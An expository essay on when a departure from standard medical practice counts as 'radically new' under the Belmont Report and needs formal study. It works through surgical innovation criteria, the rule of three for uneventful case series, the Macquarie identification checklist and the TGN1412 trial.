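# What Makes an Intervention Radically New: When a Departure from Standard Practice Needs Formal Study

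## The Belmont Report's call to study radically new procedures

Doctors often depart from standard treatment, and medical ethicists have to decide which departures need a planned study and which can go ahead as ordinary care. The best-known answer in the United States comes from the Belmont Report, a short statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. A national commission that Congress created in 1974 wrote it, and the federal government published it in 1979. In its opening paragraphs, on the boundary between research and medical practice, the report says that radically new procedures should "be made the object of formal research at an early stage". It does not explain what makes a procedure radically new, and ethicists, surgeons and regulators have since proposed quite different answers.

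### Practice and research

The commissioners wanted to know which activities a review body should examine to protect research subjects, so they sorted activities by purpose. They defined practice as an intervention meant to benefit the person who receives it, with a reasonable expectation of success. They defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so produce knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. Researchers usually work from a protocol, a written plan that states the objective and the procedures for reaching it. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, point out that some research has no such plan, but all research aims to produce "generalizable" knowledge. They find it striking that nobody has analysed that idea carefully, in the regulations or in the bioethics literature, even though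 the whole distinction depends on it.

Newness is not part of either definition, so a doctor who tries something untested in the hope of helping a particular patient is engaged in practice. Ethicists use the term "innovative practice" for giving a patient something new, untested or non-standard as care, outside a research study. The commissioners blamed some of the confusion between practice and research on the word "experimental", which people applied to any notable departure from standard treatment, even when no one was trying to learn something general from it.

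Bioethicist Jake Earl's *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* opens with a case of this kind. In January 2016 the physician Paul Marik had a 53-year-old patient who was dying of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When standard therapies failed, he gave her large intravenous doses of vitamin C with hydrocortisone and thiamine. Researchers had done early clinical studies of vitamin C in septic patients, but nobody had tried the combination in humans. She recovered, Marik treated two more patients successfully, and his hospital adopted the combination as its standard of care. Under the Commission's definition, all of this was practice, and research began only when Marik and his colleagues did a retrospective study of deaths at the hospital. They found that mortality from severe sepsis had fallen from 40.4% in late 2015 to 8.5%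 in early 2016. Such a comparison cannot rule out other causes, and critics asked for a rigorous trial before other doctors adopted the treatment.

Using purpose to separate research from practice has drawbacks. Purpose can be hard to establish even afterwards. Sethi (2019), in *Regulating for uncertainty*, cites the inquiry into the fatal operations of the thoracic surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, whose members found it difficult to determine whether he and his team had been giving care or doing research. Purpose is also a poor guide to risk. Sethi notes that an emergency team may perform an operation it has rarely or never done before with no outside review, while researchers need prior approval for an observational study that carries hardly any risk. Lantos (2020), in *The Belmont Report and Innovative Clinical Research*, doubts that research is uniquely risky and would put the various activities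 that might count as research under one system of oversight. The American Medical Association's *Ethically Sound Innovation in Medical Practice* (2022), an opinion in its code of ethics, treats innovation as distinct from both research and patient care. The Belmont Report kept to two categories, placing innovation under practice and adding a duty to study the most extreme cases.

### Three undefined expressions

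That duty depends on the meaning of a few phrases. Under the report, a clinician who departs "in a significant way" from accepted practice is innovating, but the departure does not by itself make the treatment research. A "radically new" procedure should be formally studied, and committees should insist on research for a "major innovation". The commissioners defined none of these phrases. *The Belmont Report and Innovative Practice* (2020), an article devoted to the passage, calls their discussion "brief and somewhat cryptic".

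The Belmont Report most naturally reads as a call for formal study of only the few significant departures that are radically new. "Major" probably means the same as "radically new", because the sentence about committees begins with "Thus". *Oversight in Surgical Innovation*, a paper on how hospitals might supervise new operations, attributes to the Commission the view that any care that deviates significantly from the norm calls for formal research, which would include many more operations. In *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, Roberts, Zygun and colleagues (2019) distinguish significant departures from radically new ones. They conclude that because both terms remain ill-defined, North American surgeons largely regulate their own innovations, unless a drug or device brings the innovation under the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration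 or Health Canada.

The commissioners gave the duty to "medical practice committees, for example", meaning bodies that review how doctors practise. The boards that approve research would struggle to do the job, since a doctor who regards a new operation as care has no reason to send it to them. A practice committee therefore has to notice the procedure, judge it to be radically new without a definition, and get a colleague to start a study. The Belmont Report gives it no power to compel one, because the commissioners made no specific recommendations for administrative action. Beauchamp and Saghai found that earlier drafts had given such committees the wider duty of appraising insufficiently validated techniques already in use, and that the Commission chose not to propose regulating practice largely for political reasons. In a footnote to the sentence on committees, the commissioners also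 declined to make any policy on social experimentation and left it to a successor body.

### What formal study adds

Formal study here means a planned investigation with a written protocol, stated outcomes and independent review. A surgeon who offers a new operation as care can alter it from one patient to the next, choose patients by intuition, and leave bad results unreported, but she gives up most of that freedom in a formal study.

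The most developed scheme for studying new surgical procedures is IDEAL, a set of recommendations that the Balliol Collaboration issued in 2009. As Roberts and colleagues describe it, surgeons should register a protocol before they recruit patients for the early development studies. The protocol states which patients should and should not have the operation, how surgeons will perform it, and which outcomes they will measure. Surgeons may still change their technique, since a learning curve is expected, but they should record each change and report the outcomes of all consecutive cases, including failures.

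An independent review board then examines the plan. The Belmont Report says reviewers should distinguish the nature of a risk from its probability and magnitude, check the investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies, and ask whether the research needs human subjects at all. If the research carries a significant risk of serious impairment, they should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification.

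Consent also changes when a procedure is studied formally. The person agrees to take part in research, rather than simply to receive a treatment, and may withdraw at any time. In ordinary medical practice, doctors disclose what their colleagues commonly disclose. The Belmont Report says this standard is insufficient for research, which takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It suggests a standard of "the reasonable volunteer", under which people are told enough to decide whether to take part, knowing that the procedure is not necessary for their care and perhaps not fully understood.

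During a study, investigators report unexpected harms to the review board as they occur. Trial protocols also commonly contain stopping rules, which set in advance how much harm, or how clear a benefit, will end recruitment. Innovative practice has no equivalent safeguards. Marik's hospital, for example, had not agreed on a number of deaths at which it would stop using the vitamin C combination.

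Some hospitals already require expert review and fuller consent for innovative practice, which makes the contrast less sharp. Earl supports those requirements and also wants clinicians to collect and share their results. He doubts this is enough, because shared results are weaker evidence than early, high-quality research, and a published success may lead other clinicians to adopt a treatment before anyone has tested it.

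### A threshold too low or too high

If a committee treated nearly every departure from standard practice as radically new, surgeons would have to send it every small change, and the dangerous proposals would be harder to spot among the trivial ones. Surgeons adjust their technique all the time, and the systematic review *Surgeon views regarding the adoption of a novel surgical innovation* reports that they are already unsure whether a minor modification to an existing operation needs ethics review. Formal studies of these changes would also often be uninformative. Roberts and colleagues explain that a trial needs a very large number of patients to detect a difference between two versions of an operation that differ only slightly, and that several small changes may together improve outcomes even if a trial of any one of them shows no difference.

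Delay also harms patients. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Sethi reports, problems in identifying and obtaining the right ethics approval substantially delayed experimental vaccines when speed was crucial. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues more generally that any guidelines, however well meant, may impede innovation unnecessarily. Earl's example is the arterial switch, an operation for babies born with the two main arteries of the heart transposed. For decades it gave worse results than the alternatives, but it later proved safer and more effective. A rigorous early trial would have shown it to be inferior and might have ended its development.

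The arterial switch is weaker evidence for a high threshold than it first appears, because any plausible definition would have counted it as radically new. The case is evidence against running a decisive trial too soon. The commissioners' phrase "at an early stage" is as vague as the rest of the passage. Surgeons can study an operation formally without randomising anyone. Under IDEAL, they register and report the early cases while the technique is still changing. They compare the operation with the current standard, ideally in a randomised trial, only once many surgeons are starting to adopt it.

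Delaying formal study of a new procedure can make a randomised trial harder to run later. Roberts and colleagues describe how surgeons who have grown used to a procedure lose equipoise, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes it acceptable to assign patients by chance. Their example is damage control laparotomy, in which surgeons cut short an abdominal operation on a badly injured patient and finish it after time in intensive care. It spread on very little evidence comparing it with completing the surgery in one operation, and surgeons who now expect a poor outcome without it are unwilling to randomise patients.

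If the threshold is too high, untested interventions spread, and by the time anyone wants to test them it may be too late. Earl calls the wide adoption of a harmful or useless intervention "runaway diffusion". His main example is the stent, a small tube that holds open a narrowed coronary artery. Doctors introduced stents as innovative practice in the 1980s and came to use them as a first treatment for stable coronary artery disease. In 2007 a randomised trial called COURAGE showed that adding stents to the best drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks, and a later trial found stenting no better than a placebo for chest pain. Studies in the early 1990s had already compared stents with other surgical procedures, and the results helped to make them popular. A committee would therefore have needed to insist on the right comparison as well as on formal study.

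Writers disagree about how to weigh the two errors. The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu would allow almost no innovation outside research. They estimate that rigorous testing of all standard medical practices would show 35% of them to be harmful or of no benefit, and they expect untested innovations to do no better. Earl replies that the proportion matters less than the size of the harms and benefits. Adopting a useless HIV test and an effective baldness cure is far worse than adopting an effective HIV test and a useless baldness cure, though half of the innovations fail in each case. That is a good objection to their inference, but it does not give a committee a number to work with either. Earl proposes that clinicians should have to justify two departures to reviewers, one from the best current treatment and one from the expectation that doctors will study what they do. A committee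 could then ask why nobody is running a study without first agreeing on what is radically new.

The errors can also reinforce each other. If research is heavily regulated and care is not, doctors have a reason to label what they do as care. *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* blames the commissioners for this, arguing that by constraining all research but not care, they encouraged clinicians to act without evidence.

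### New to the world, to the hospital or to the clinician

A procedure can be new in one place and routine in another, and the Belmont Report does not specify whose standard practice it means. Earl lists personal, institutional, local, national and international standards as possible baselines. The most important questions are whether anyone has done the procedure before, whether this hospital has, and whether this clinician has.

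People who work with innovations mix up different senses of the word. In the British case studies in *What Are Patients Told About Innovative Surgical Procedures?*, surgeons called their procedures innovative because evidence was lacking, because of their own experience with them, or because the procedures were not routine in the United Kingdom. One surgeon had found a single published report, on nine or ten patients, and still could not decide whether his technique was a new procedure or a variation on an old one. The American Medical Association's *Ethically Sound Innovation in Medical Practice* (2014), a report by its ethics council, includes introducing an innovation into one's own clinical practice among the meanings of "innovation". By contrast, a panel of Australian pharmacists and doctors judged in *A Framework for Ethical and Clinical Governance Evaluation of Innovative Medicines*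 that a medicine without approval in Australia was not innovative if regulators abroad had approved it for the same condition.

The choice of baseline affects what a study could find out. If a procedure is new to the world, nobody knows whether it is safe and effective, which is the question the commissioners wanted formal research to answer. If it is new only to the hospital, evidence may already exist, but it is uncertain whether this team can match the earlier results, which depend on anaesthetists, nurses and aftercare as well as the surgeon. If it is new only to the clinician, the risk comes from her learning curve, and training and supervision will help her patients more than a research protocol. Formal study therefore suits the first case best, though a hospital that ignores the other two will miss some of the risk.

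A procedure can be new to the world without being radically new. Marik's combination was a world first, but he assembled it from familiar substances. Earl prefers to measure departures against what a panel of impartial experts would recommend based on all the available evidence. By that standard, a surgeon who operates in the afternoon while her colleagues operate in the morning has broken with local custom but has not innovated. This is a better baseline than one hospital's habits, but it doesn't show how large a departure is.

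Writers have proposed several criteria to fill that gap. Some look for a changed or unknown risk profile, meaning an intervention's possible harms and benefits and how likely and how large each is. Others look for a new technique or mechanism, for distance from a validated precedent, or for the number of people exposed. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* cites an earlier interview study in which surgeons named newness, degree of change, level of risk, impact and the need for formal processes. The last of these is circular, because the criteria are meant to determine when formal study is needed. Robert Levine, who advised the Commission, preferred the term "nonvalidated practices", which does not refer to novelty.

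## A changed or unknown risk profile

Ethicists care about departures from standard practice mainly because patients may fare better or worse than they would have under the standard treatment. On this view, a committee should pay more attention to an operation's risk profile than to how new it looks. If a change doesn't alter the likely harms and benefits, there is nothing to learn from a study. In *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, the philosopher Alex John London (2006) developed this idea into a criterion for distinguishing one surgical procedure from another.

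### Which changes count

Most differences between two operations don't affect the patient. London imagines a surgical team that wears blue gloves instead of transparent ones. He thinks we could call this an insignificant change or no change at all. The colour would matter only if it affected a relevant process or outcome. Mastroleo and Holzer write in *New non-validated practice* (2019) that swapping blue gloves for indigo ones would usually be a mere variation, but swapping powdered latex for nitrile could be a significant change, because latex allergies are a major concern.

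London measures outcomes by "net therapeutic advantage", a term he takes from the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman. This is an intervention's effect on the disease, on symptoms and on the patient's ability to function, discounted by its side effects. For surgery, London adds practical considerations, such as how reliably other competent teams can repeat the operation. A technique that only its inventor can perform well is worth less than an equally effective one that most surgeons could learn.

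Operations can differ in their aims or in their means. A radical mastectomy removes the whole breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes, while a lumpectomy removes only the tumour and a border of normal tissue. Two operations with the same aim may differ because one is open and the other is keyhole surgery. They may also differ in smaller details, such as whether the surgeon cuts with a scalpel or a laser, or closes with sutures or staples. London would ignore any of these differences unless there is reason to believe that it is likely to affect net therapeutic advantage. Simple operations can allow wide variation in technique. London quotes a surgeon who takes the large number of techniques for repairing a groin hernia as a sign that the choice between them often doesn't matter.

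This criterion exempts most of a surgeon's daily adjustments, as a workable threshold must. It can also cover changes that look trivial. Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation*, point out that changing an instrument's colour might cause someone to mistake it for another. London's criterion can cover this case, since colour would then have a causal effect, but someone has to think of the mechanism first.

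### High, changed and unknown risks

Some changes that meet London's criterion don't need a formal study. A risk can be high but well known, changed by a known amount, or unknown.

If an operation has killed one patient in ten over several thousand recorded cases, a surgeon needs a very good reason to perform it and must tell the patient the figure, but another study of the death rate would add almost nothing. Now suppose a surgeon starts offering a routine operation to patients in their eighties, and good records from other hospitals show twice the usual rate of complications at that age. The risk profile has changed, so the difference is genuine in London's sense. The surgeon should change what she tells patients and perhaps whom she accepts, but the information she needs already exists.

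When the risk is unknown, a study can change what doctors do. Suppose the standard operation harms 5% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to harm 1% or 9%. The next patient's expected risk is 5% with either operation. If surgeons treat the next 1,000 patients without finding out more, they should expect 50 complications whichever operation they choose. If they first learn the new operation's true rate, they will adopt it if the rate is 1% and reject it if the rate is 9%, and the expected number falls to 30. If the new operation were already known to harm 5%, a study would prevent no complications. The calculation leaves out patients harmed during the study, so it supports studies that are small compared with the number of people who will later have the operation.

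Consent is also harder when the risk is unknown, because the doctor can't give the patient a figure, such as a 10% risk of death, to weigh against the disease she has.

London treats risk and uncertainty as separate reasons for action. Greater uncertainty about an operation's merits strengthens the surgeon's duty to assess it by a method that yields reliable information, while greater risk to patients strengthens the duty to choose an option that serves their own health interests. A high but known risk is therefore more a reason to protect patients than to study the operation. He makes an exception for unforeseeable emergencies in which no standard treatment is available and there is no time to evaluate an alternative. A surgeon may then be obliged to improvise.

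Besides randomised trials, London recommends prospective databases and "tracker trials", which monitor a procedure while surgeons are still changing it. He cites the Duke Cardiovascular Disease Databank, whose statistical models made predictions that agreed well with three major randomised trials of coronary bypass surgery. He says databases work best when the treatment has a pronounced effect and doctors understand the normal course of the disease, and are less useful for an operation that might be slightly better or worse than the standard one.

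An intervention's benefits can be as unknown as its harms. A committee that watched only for complications would not have discovered that stents did not prevent heart attacks.

### What a run of uneventful cases shows

A surgeon who has had no complications with a new operation may feel sure it is safe long before she has done enough cases to know. Suppose a standard operation has caused complications in 200 of 10,000 recorded cases. With so many cases, the estimated rate of about 2% is precise, with a range of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. A surgeon then reports 20 cases of a new operation with no complications.

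Twenty cases without a complication look better than the standard operation's 2% complication rate, but they are very weak evidence that the new operation is safer. If the new operation had the same 2% rate, a surgeon would still have about a 67% chance of getting through 20 cases without a complication. If its rate were 10%, five times as high, about one surgeon in eight would still have no complications after 20 cases.

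To find out how high the true rate could be, call it p. The chance that one case passes without a complication is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a perfect record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 20 cases, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is the upper 95% bound on the rate, not its most likely value. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 series of this length would be free of complications. Twenty cases therefore cannot show whether the new operation is safer than the standard one or seven times as dangerous.

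Longer series allow a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. He recommends it for series of more than 30 patients, though it is still close at 20.

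| Cases with no complication | Upper 95% bound, exact | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A surgeon therefore needs about 150 uneventful cases before she can say with 95% confidence that the new operation's complication rate is no higher than the old one's 2%. To rule out a harm that strikes one patient in 1,000, she needs about 3,000, which is why doctors often learn of rare harms only once a treatment is in wide use. A single complication raises that number to about 4,700. The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* offers a formula for small early studies that lets investigators choose another. A committee worried about death or paralysis might reasonably prefer 99%, which raises the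 3 to 4.6.

Eypasch applied the rule to well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Under the rule, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. He thought it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis based on a single such study.

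Even these bounds can be too reassuring. They hold only if investigators noticed every complication and future patients resemble the ones in the series. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of earlier studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. London adds that surgeons may select their patients, and that good results are more likely to be published. Following twenty fit patients for a month after surgery reveals little about the risks to frail patients, or about complications that take years to appear.

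The rule also doesn't help when patients would suffer the event anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had received methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken it.

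### Dropping the word "innovation"

Birchley and colleagues arrived at the risk criterion differently, while looking for a definition of surgical innovation that regulators could use. They collected 220 sources on innovation, in surgery and other fields, and analysed 72 closely. The ideas they found fell under five headings: the purpose of an innovation, the place where it happens, the process, the product and the person responsible. Writers contradicted one another under each heading. For example, some counted an established operation as innovation when it was introduced at a new hospital, and others did not. Some relied on the surgeon's intentions, which are hard for an outsider to check.

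Birchley and colleagues concluded that no single definition would serve every purpose, and that people can use the word to avoid scrutiny. They propose dropping it from serious discussion of how to evaluate and regulate surgery, though they accept that surgeons will go on using it. They think regulators should instead decide what worries them about an operation and define that. Their own concerns are safety and transparency, so they want surgeons to report and monitor any change to an invasive procedure, planned or unplanned, that results in "an uncertain risk profile".

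A committee would consider how far a procedure's differences from existing ones give it a substantially new risk profile. It would then consider how much of that profile it can anticipate because the components are tried and tested, and what new risks come from combining them for the first time. In Paul Marik's sepsis treatment, for example, the three ingredients were familiar, so a committee could have anticipated many of the possible harms. It could not have predicted how the ingredients would act together in a patient with sepsis, or whether they would save her life. The treatment needed a study because of those questions, not because the combination was new.

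An outsider can apply the proposal by looking up how much is known about a procedure, which is an advantage over definitions that rely on a surgeon's account of her own work. The proposal is also narrower than some other definitions. One that Birchley and colleagues collected treats a procedure as innovative if it has a different risk profile from standard practice, needs new training, uses a different anatomical approach, might cost more or has outcomes that nobody has described. Under that definition, an operation that differed from standard practice only in costing more would qualify.

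However, Birchley and colleagues do not say how new a risk profile must be to count as "substantially new", or how much uncertainty is too much. They also accept that even minor differences introduce new uncertainties, so their proposal, read literally, would cover almost every change. Dropping the word "innovation" removes some confusion about what regulators are looking for, but a committee still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

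### Is the criterion circular?

A committee is supposed to call for a study when the risk profile has changed, but often only a study can show whether it has. Birchley and colleagues cite writers who argue that nobody can know the risks and benefits of a new procedure in advance and that decades may pass before they are clear. The Macquarie tool, a checklist for surgeons, largely avoids this problem because its questions are about newness rather than consequences, though Birchley and colleagues think it is easy to circumvent.

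One reply is that a committee only needs to know what the surgeon expects. This is often enough, because, as London observes, people who deliberately depart from standard practice almost always believe the change will be an improvement. A surgeon who offers a new operation because she thinks it is better expects a different balance of benefit and harm, so she can't tell the committee that nothing important has changed. The reply helps less when a surgeon makes a change for convenience or to save money, because she expects the same outcomes and may be wrong.

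Another reply is to estimate the risk from similar, established procedures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example involving contrast agents, which radiologists inject into patients to make parts of the body show up on a scan. In the example, the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent.

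Winkler and colleagues think this ignores useful information. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and updates it as results come in. Their prior has an average of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. This prior carries about as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. They also tried priors equivalent to data from between one and 5,000 patients, all with the same average, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

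Much of this reassurance comes from the assumption that the two agents are alike. Before anyone had received the new agent, the prior already put the upper bound at 0.75%, less than half of what the rule of three gives after 167 uneventful cases. The assumption is sensible if the new agent is a close chemical relative of the old one. If it works differently, the old agent's record may be a poor guide, and the low figure is only a guess, despite its apparent precision. Starting from a neutral prior does not solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues found that for 20 uneventful cases, the priors statisticians use to represent ignorance give upper bounds from almost zero to 13.3%.

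They are right, however, that an upper bound is a poor estimate of the risk. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, and on that figure she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average of a distribution based on all the available information, they put her chance at 5.3%. The upper bound, though meant to be cautious, had made the danger to her look smaller. A surgeon would also be misusing the bound if they told a patient that a new operation carried a 14% risk because 20 uneventful cases could not rule it out. The bound is much more useful for deciding whether enough is known about a risk than for advising a patient.

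Surgeons who argue that every operation is unique also have trouble justifying risk estimates based on similar procedures. London points out that surgeons can learn from experience only if they can compare one operation with another. If they can compare operations well enough to predict that a new technique will be safe, they can usually compare them well enough to study it.

The best answer to the circularity objection is to require formal study when a procedure's risks are unknown. A committee can establish without a study that surgeons have performed an operation only 20 times, which is too few to know its true complication rate. Birchley and colleagues in effect recommend this approach, since they want regulators to identify how much is known in advance about a procedure's safety and efficacy.

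Used alone, this trigger would require studies of far too many changes, including indigo gloves, which nobody has ever tested in a trial. London's requirement of a likely causal effect is needed to limit it. A committee could combine the two by asking what the worst outcome is that the evidence still makes credible, and whether it would change anyone's choice of treatment. A new glove colour would not need a study, but the operation with 20 uneventful cases would, because its complication rate could still credibly be 14%, which would put most surgeons off when the standard operation has a rate of 2%. For the contrast agent, the answer depends on whether the committee believes that the new agent is similar enough to the old one, which the statistics cannot establish.

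## A new technique, device or mechanism

A committee that estimates a new treatment's risk from the record of an old one has to judge whether the two are alike. Some writers would use this judgement to decide whether an intervention needs formal study. They ask whether it is new in kind, meaning that it uses a technique, device or causal process that nobody has used in this way before. A committee can find this out before anyone has had the treatment, because a surgeon knows in advance which instruments she will use and on which organ, and a drug company knows which molecule it wants its drug to act on.

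### The Macquarie definition

The most detailed version of this view for surgery comes from an applied ethics team in Sydney. Macquarie University reports that the team worked with surgeons, nurses and hospital managers on a definition that would let people recognise an innovation before a surgeon used it in the operating room. The definition appears in the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019). Under this definition, an operation is innovative if its technique or device is new in at least one of three ways.

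| | Technique | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Altogether new | The first face transplant | The first use of a laparoscope, the camera for keyhole surgery |
| New to this part of the body | An established way of joining vessels or bowel, used in a new place | A laparoscope used on a new organ |
| New to this group of patients | An adult operation performed on children | A device used in people whose other illnesses may affect the result |

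Most surgical innovation consists of small changes to techniques, devices or the choice of patients, according to an article in the college's *Bulletin* that Moura (2025) summarises in *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation*.

The question about the part of the body applies to techniques surgeons already trust. A join that holds in one place may leak in another, where the blood supply is poorer or the tissue is under more tension. The researchers exclude operations such as fixing fractures, which aren't specific to one part of the body. Otherwise the first use of a standard plate on each bone would count as an innovation.

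The question about patients applies even if neither the technique nor the site has changed. An operation with a good record in adults may have different results in children. The definition covers only groups whose results may differ in this way, so a surgeon's first operation on a left-handed patient doesn't count as an innovation.

Taken literally, the definition covers very small changes. Its examples include a different position or size of incision, alongside surgical robots and implants made from new materials. The researchers therefore add three questions about the degree of change: whether anyone has described the likely outcomes, whether the results would be publishable or suitable for other surgeons to adopt, and whether the surgeon or her team needs special preparation. The first question repeats the test of unknown risk. The other two are easier to answer but less closely related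 to patients' safety.

### The checklist

The researchers turned the definition into a yes-or-no checklist, the Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool. Its first questions are whether the hospital and the surgeon have each used all the planned techniques, instruments and devices before. Neither question is part of the definition, because an established operation can be new to a hospital without being an innovation. Blakely, Selwood and colleagues (2016) explain in *Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)* that they included both because unfamiliarity can affect patients' safety whether or not the operation is an innovation. After a "no", the hospital should ask about training, supervision, resources, what the patient has been told and how the operation has gone elsewhere.

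The remaining questions ask whether surgeons routinely use the same techniques and devices:

- for this condition
- in patients of this sex, where sex makes a difference
- in patients of this age
- in patients with the same other illnesses

No question mentions the part of the body, so a surgeon who uses a technique on a new organ has to report the change in her answer about the condition she is treating. Suppose she plans to operate on a child with a stapling device that she and her colleagues use every week on adults. She would answer "yes" to every question except the one about age. A single "no" flags the operation, and the hospital would then ask her about the likely outcomes, whether the operation would interest other surgeons, and any special preparation.

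Blakely and colleagues planned to try the checklist at one public and one private hospital in New South Wales, for six weeks or 100 operations, whichever came first. At least two members of the surgical team would complete it separately for each operation, so the researchers could see how often the answers agreed. Because there was no accepted measure of innovation, the researchers planned to compare the answers with the hospitals' existing procedures and the opinions of staff. They did not design the pilot to show whether the checklist makes surgery safer. They warned that staff who complete the checklist before an operation may miss changes the surgeon makes during it.

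### Four criticisms of the tool

In *Have we made progress in identifying (surgical) innovation?* (2019), Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues call the Macquarie work "a major advance" on earlier definitions. But in the longer paper that proposes dropping the word "innovation", Birchley and colleagues make four criticisms of the tool.

One objection is that "new" means almost the same as "innovative", so the definition replaces one vague word with another. It still makes sense to call something new and then ask whether it is an innovation. The Macquarie team could reply that the definition relies mostly on its specific questions. Whether a hospital has used a device before is a factual question that people can answer without agreeing on what "new" means.

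Birchley and colleagues also argue that nothing is entirely new. Even a radical operation consists largely of established techniques, such as dissection, so a surgeon can present almost any procedure as a modification of an old one. This is a serious problem for the "altogether new" category, for which the definition gives examples but no test. A surgeon could describe even the first face transplant as an extension of microsurgery, which the definition lists as a separate example. The problem is smaller for the questions about the part of the body and the group of patients, because they assume that the technique is old. But most of the Belmont Report's "radically new" procedures would belong in the "altogether new" category, so that is where a committee most needs a test.

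The third criticism is that the checklist is deliberately broad and produces many false alarms, which the surgeon has to sort out. For example, manufacturers often sell "me-too" devices that essentially duplicate existing ones, and the checklist would flag each of them the first time a hospital used it. Blakely and colleagues have a good reply: the checklist only identifies operations that may need extra support and does not settle whether they are innovative. The burden of a false alarm then depends on what the hospital does after a flag. If the checklist flags 30 operations out of 100 and only two need a study, five-minute conversations about the other 28 would take less than two and a half hours in total. But if every flag led to a protocol and an ethics review, the hospital would soon abandon the checklist.

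Birchley and colleagues doubt that surgeons should judge their own work, because surgeons have conflicts of interest and disagree about what counts as innovation. The Macquarie team has considered asking whole theatre teams to complete the checklist, but Birchley and colleagues fear that junior staff would defer to the surgeon. Separate forms, as in the pilot, would help. A hospital can also check its purchasing records to see whether a device is new, but it has no similar record of changes in technique. Blakely and colleagues accept that innovations are hard to identify when they involve no purchase of new equipment.

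The Royal College of Surgeons of England mentions a breast surgeon who devised a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" and performed it without any peer review. The case showed how many patients a new procedure can harm without proper oversight. A checklist that relied on this surgeon's word would have given patients little protection. Its first two questions would also have flagged only the first of these operations, because by the second, both the surgeon and the hospital had already used the technique.

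### Why a new mechanism weakens the evidence

An intervention's mechanism is the causal process by which it produces its effects. Doctors can predict what will happen to the next patient from what happened to earlier ones only if the same causes are at work. If 10,000 people have taken a painkiller safely, the next patient will probably be safe too, because the drug will do in her body what it did in theirs. But her doctor can't use their experience to predict the effects of a new painkiller that works by suppressing part of the immune system.

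Often nobody is sure whether two interventions work in the same way. Let q be the probability that they do, r the rate of harm with the old intervention, and s the rate to expect from the new one if its mechanism is different. The estimated risk of the new intervention is then:

q × r + (1 − q) × s

Suppose the old intervention harms 0.1% of patients, and doctors are 90% sure that the new one works in the same way. If it doesn't, they expect it to harm 10%. Their overall estimate of harm from the new intervention is then 1.09%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the chance that it works differently. Studying more patients who had the old intervention could hardly lower this estimate, which would still be 1% even if the old intervention never caused harm. To lower it more, investigators have to learn how the new intervention works, or try it cautiously and observe the results.

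In practice q and s are often little better than guesses, so a committee shouldn't take such an estimate too literally. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues in effect assumed that q was close to 1.

The UK's Medical Research Council advises developers of complex interventions to identify, before a trial, an intervention's components and the mechanisms by which they will affect outcomes, so that they can predict how the components will interact. The Royal College of Surgeons of England reproduces this advice for surgeons.

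### The TGN1412 trial

A drug trial in London shows how badly a prediction can fail when the mechanism is new. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which help direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one from the target it recognises and another through CD28, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. The company expected it mainly to increase the number of T cells that restrain the immune system.

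The first human trial began at Northwick Park Hospital on 13 March 2006. Staff gave six healthy men the antibody and two others a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much. The men received their infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before anyone realized it was dangerous.

Within about 90 minutes, the six men developed headaches, pain, nausea and fever. They were having a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release huge quantities of signaling proteins. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) describes multiple-organ failure and the amputation of fingers and toes. All six survived, but according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007), some suffered long-term consequences.

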